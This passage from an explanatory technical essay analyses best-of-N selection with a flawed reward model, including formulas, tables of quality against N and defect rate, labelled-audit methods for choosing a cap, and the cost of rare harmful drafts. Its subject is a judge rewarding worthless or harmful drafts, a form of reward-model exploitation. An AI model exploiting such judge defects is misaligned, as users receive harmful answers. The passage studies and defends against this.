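V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1−u) dQ(u).

The factor u^N (1−u) is the chance that the best draft so far ranks below u and the new one ranks above u. Since a chance is never negative, if Q never falls, an extra draft never lowers average quality and no cap is needed.

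Best-of-N can work even when the judge's scores are inaccurate. In an example from Wahi, the judge adds the same amount to every score. All the scores are wrong, but the judge still ranks the drafts correctly, so best-of-N picks the best one.

The formula also shows that the judge has to be right about rarer drafts as N grows. The factor is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the value of a tenth draft depends mostly on the judge's ranking near the 90th percentile, and the value of a 65th draft mostly on its ranking near the 98th.

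If the judge is good, a low cap loses much of the possible gain in quality. In the experiment with medical and science rubrics, a cap of 4 would have given up more than half the gain from choosing among 40 answers. The loss is greatest when good drafts are rare. A set of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including one of the best 0.1% of drafts. Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee for best-of-N only when N exceeds a multiple of C·log(1/ε), where C measures how rare good drafts are and ε is the judge's error, with quality scored from 0 to 1. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, C·log(1/ε) is about 3,000.

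The condition on Q is the weak point, because to do without a cap, a developer has to know that quality doesn't fall anywhere in the ranking, including among drafts too rare to appear in any test. Showing this is at least as hard as showing that d is small.

### A smaller defect raises the best N

The judge that gives its top 1% of scores to worthless drafts shows how the two remedies interact. With a defect of size d, average quality is

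V(N) = N/(N+1) × (1−d)^(N+1).

Suppose the developer improves the judge so that only the top 0.1% or 0.01% of scores go to worthless drafts.

| Size of defect | Best N | Quality at best N | Quality at N = 9 | Quality at N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With the 1% defect, no choice of N raises quality above 0.81. Reducing the defect to 0.1% raises quality to 0.89 at the old cap of 9, and then raising the cap to 31 brings it to 0.94. If the developer had raised the cap to 31 before improving the judge, quality would have dropped to 0.70.

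A better judge isn't enough by itself either. The judge with the 0.1% defect does worse when picking from 256 drafts than the judge with the 1% defect does when picking from nine. The best N is roughly 1/√d, where d is the defect rate, so making the defect 100 times rarer raises the best N only about tenfold.

The same square root appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which analyses a quantilising agent that sees false rewards in some situations. Applied to drafts, the rule is to pick at random among those that score at least δ. Suppose the judge overrates at most a share d of all drafts, scores the rest correctly, and gives at least a share 1 − δ of drafts a score of δ or more. Average quality is then at least

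δ × (1 − d/(1−δ)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √d, which guarantees (1 − √d)². This is 0.81 for a 1% defect and 0.94 for a 0.1% defect, the same as the peaks in the table. But the developer again needs to know d to set this threshold.

### Finding a cap from labelled answers

Gui and colleagues propose an audit that checks directly for the drop in quality. They tested it on the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier, using 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task.

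1. They label every answer as correct or incorrect.
2. They split the prompts into two halves, with the same mix of generators in each.
3. On one half, they rank each prompt's answers by the judge's score and compare the top four with all 32.
4. If the top four are correct less often than average, they find the N, from 1 to 32, that gives the most correct winners on that half. That becomes the cap. Otherwise N stays at 32.
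5. They test the cap on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Splitting the data prevents the optimizer's curse from flattering the chosen cap. One labelled pool is enough to calculate the result for every N up to its size. If a pool has K answers, and c_j is the share of prompts on which the answer in place j from the bottom is correct, best-of-N is correct with probability

Σ c_j × C(j−1, N−1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K,

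where C(K, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers from K. The fraction is the chance that the answer in place j is the best of N answers picked at random.

In the six combinations where the top four did worse than average, all in code generation, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 answers (95% interval 5.2 to 13.8). Across all 65 combinations, it raised accuracy by 0.85 points. A rank-based version of soft best-of-N, with its setting chosen from the same labels, did about equally well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.7 points.

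These six cases are better evidence for replacing a bad judge than for capping N for a good one. Accuracy was highest at N = 1, where the judge isn't used at all, in four of them and at N = 2 in the other two. The six reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%, so an ordinary test on pairs would have shown that they were unreliable. Gui and colleagues confirm that such a test predicted where a cap would help almost as well as their audit did.

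The audit's trigger would also miss the 1% defect. With that judge, the top four of 32 drafts have an average quality of about 0.85, far above the overall average of 0.49. N would therefore stay at 32, where quality is 0.70 instead of 0.81. A developer should calculate the result at every N, even when the top four look good. If quality has a single peak, Gui and colleagues also recommend stopping at the first N where another answer no longer helps, which would give the cap of 9.

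The best N can change with how the judge's input is formatted. In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues used the reward model Tulu-3 8B to choose among 256 answers to mathematics problems. When the model was given each question with its answer, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and showed no clear decline afterwards. When it was given only the answer, formatted as a user's message, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Removing the question but keeping the usual layout caused no clear decline, so the layout may have mattered more than the missing question. A developer who edits the judge's prompt should therefore repeat the audit.

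An audit can't show that an N larger than the audited pool is safe, because a larger N can expose defects too rare to have appeared in that pool. Keeping N at 32 after a clean audit is reasonable, but raising it to 1,000 would be a guess.

### Auditing advice

Programs labelled the answers in Gui and colleagues' audit. For advice, a person would have to read about 16,000 drafts, which would take nearly 550 hours at two minutes each. Labelling only each request's top four drafts and another four picked at random would take about 140 hours. That would show whether the top drafts are worse than average, but it would estimate the best N less precisely.

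The labels have to be more trustworthy than the judge. A cheaper model could supply them, but if it also overrates confident, warm drafts, the audit won't reveal the judge's bias. People who haven't seen the judge's scores are a safer source of labels, and they would probably agree most about plain faults, such as a false claim about the law or advice to resign too early. How much weight the father's health deserves depends on the woman, so a stranger's label can't settle whether a draft gives it enough.

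One cap may not suit every request. Gui and colleagues point out that quality may peak at a small N for easy requests and a large N for hard ones, so the average can have several peaks and describe neither group. They recommend checking the groups separately, but each group needs its own labels.

Yano and colleagues propose a way to choose N without labels. They assume that the scores come from two overlapping bell curves, and treat the group with the higher average as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower group has the wider spread, their program estimates the N at which the highest-scoring wrong answer will outscore the highest-scoring right one, and stops there.

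The method assumes that right answers score higher on average, which is part of what an audit needs to check. If the judge prefers flattering drafts, the "right" group will consist of those drafts. Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of the top scores, computed without labels, poorly predicted where a cap would help. Yano and colleagues' rule uses a different measure, but this finding is a reason to check any label-free cap against some labelled drafts.

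### Average quality and rare harm

Gui and colleagues count every wrong answer equally in their audit. That suits programs that users will test again, but a draft that costs the woman her income is much worse than one that wastes five minutes. Suppose the judge has the 0.1% defect, and the drafts at the top are harmful instead of worthless. Ordinary drafts still range from 0 to 1 in quality. The table shows how the best N depends on how harmful those top drafts are.

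| Quality of a harmful draft | N with the best average | Average quality | Chance of returning a harmful draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| −10 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.9% |
| −100 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.2% |
| −1,000 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.1% |

In the last row even a single draft does more harm than good on average, so the system shouldn't answer at all. The generator and the judge are the same in every row. A cap of 31 might therefore be sensible for short stories, while questions about drug doses need a much lower one.

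Very rare harm is also nearly impossible to measure. To show that at most one winner in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label 30,000 winners and find none harmful. A developer who can't label that many has to rely on the relative guarantee, or add a second check, only for serious harm, that removes flagged drafts before the judge chooses.

If such a check catches 90% of harmful drafts, the probability that a draft is harmful and passes the check is d/10, so the upper limit on the risk falls from N·d to N·d/10. The developer could then draw ten times as many drafts under the same limit, even if the judge prefers the harmful drafts that the check misses. However, the developer would need labelled harmful drafts to measure the 90%, and if one draft in 10,000 is harmful, collecting 100 of them would mean reading about a million ordinary drafts.
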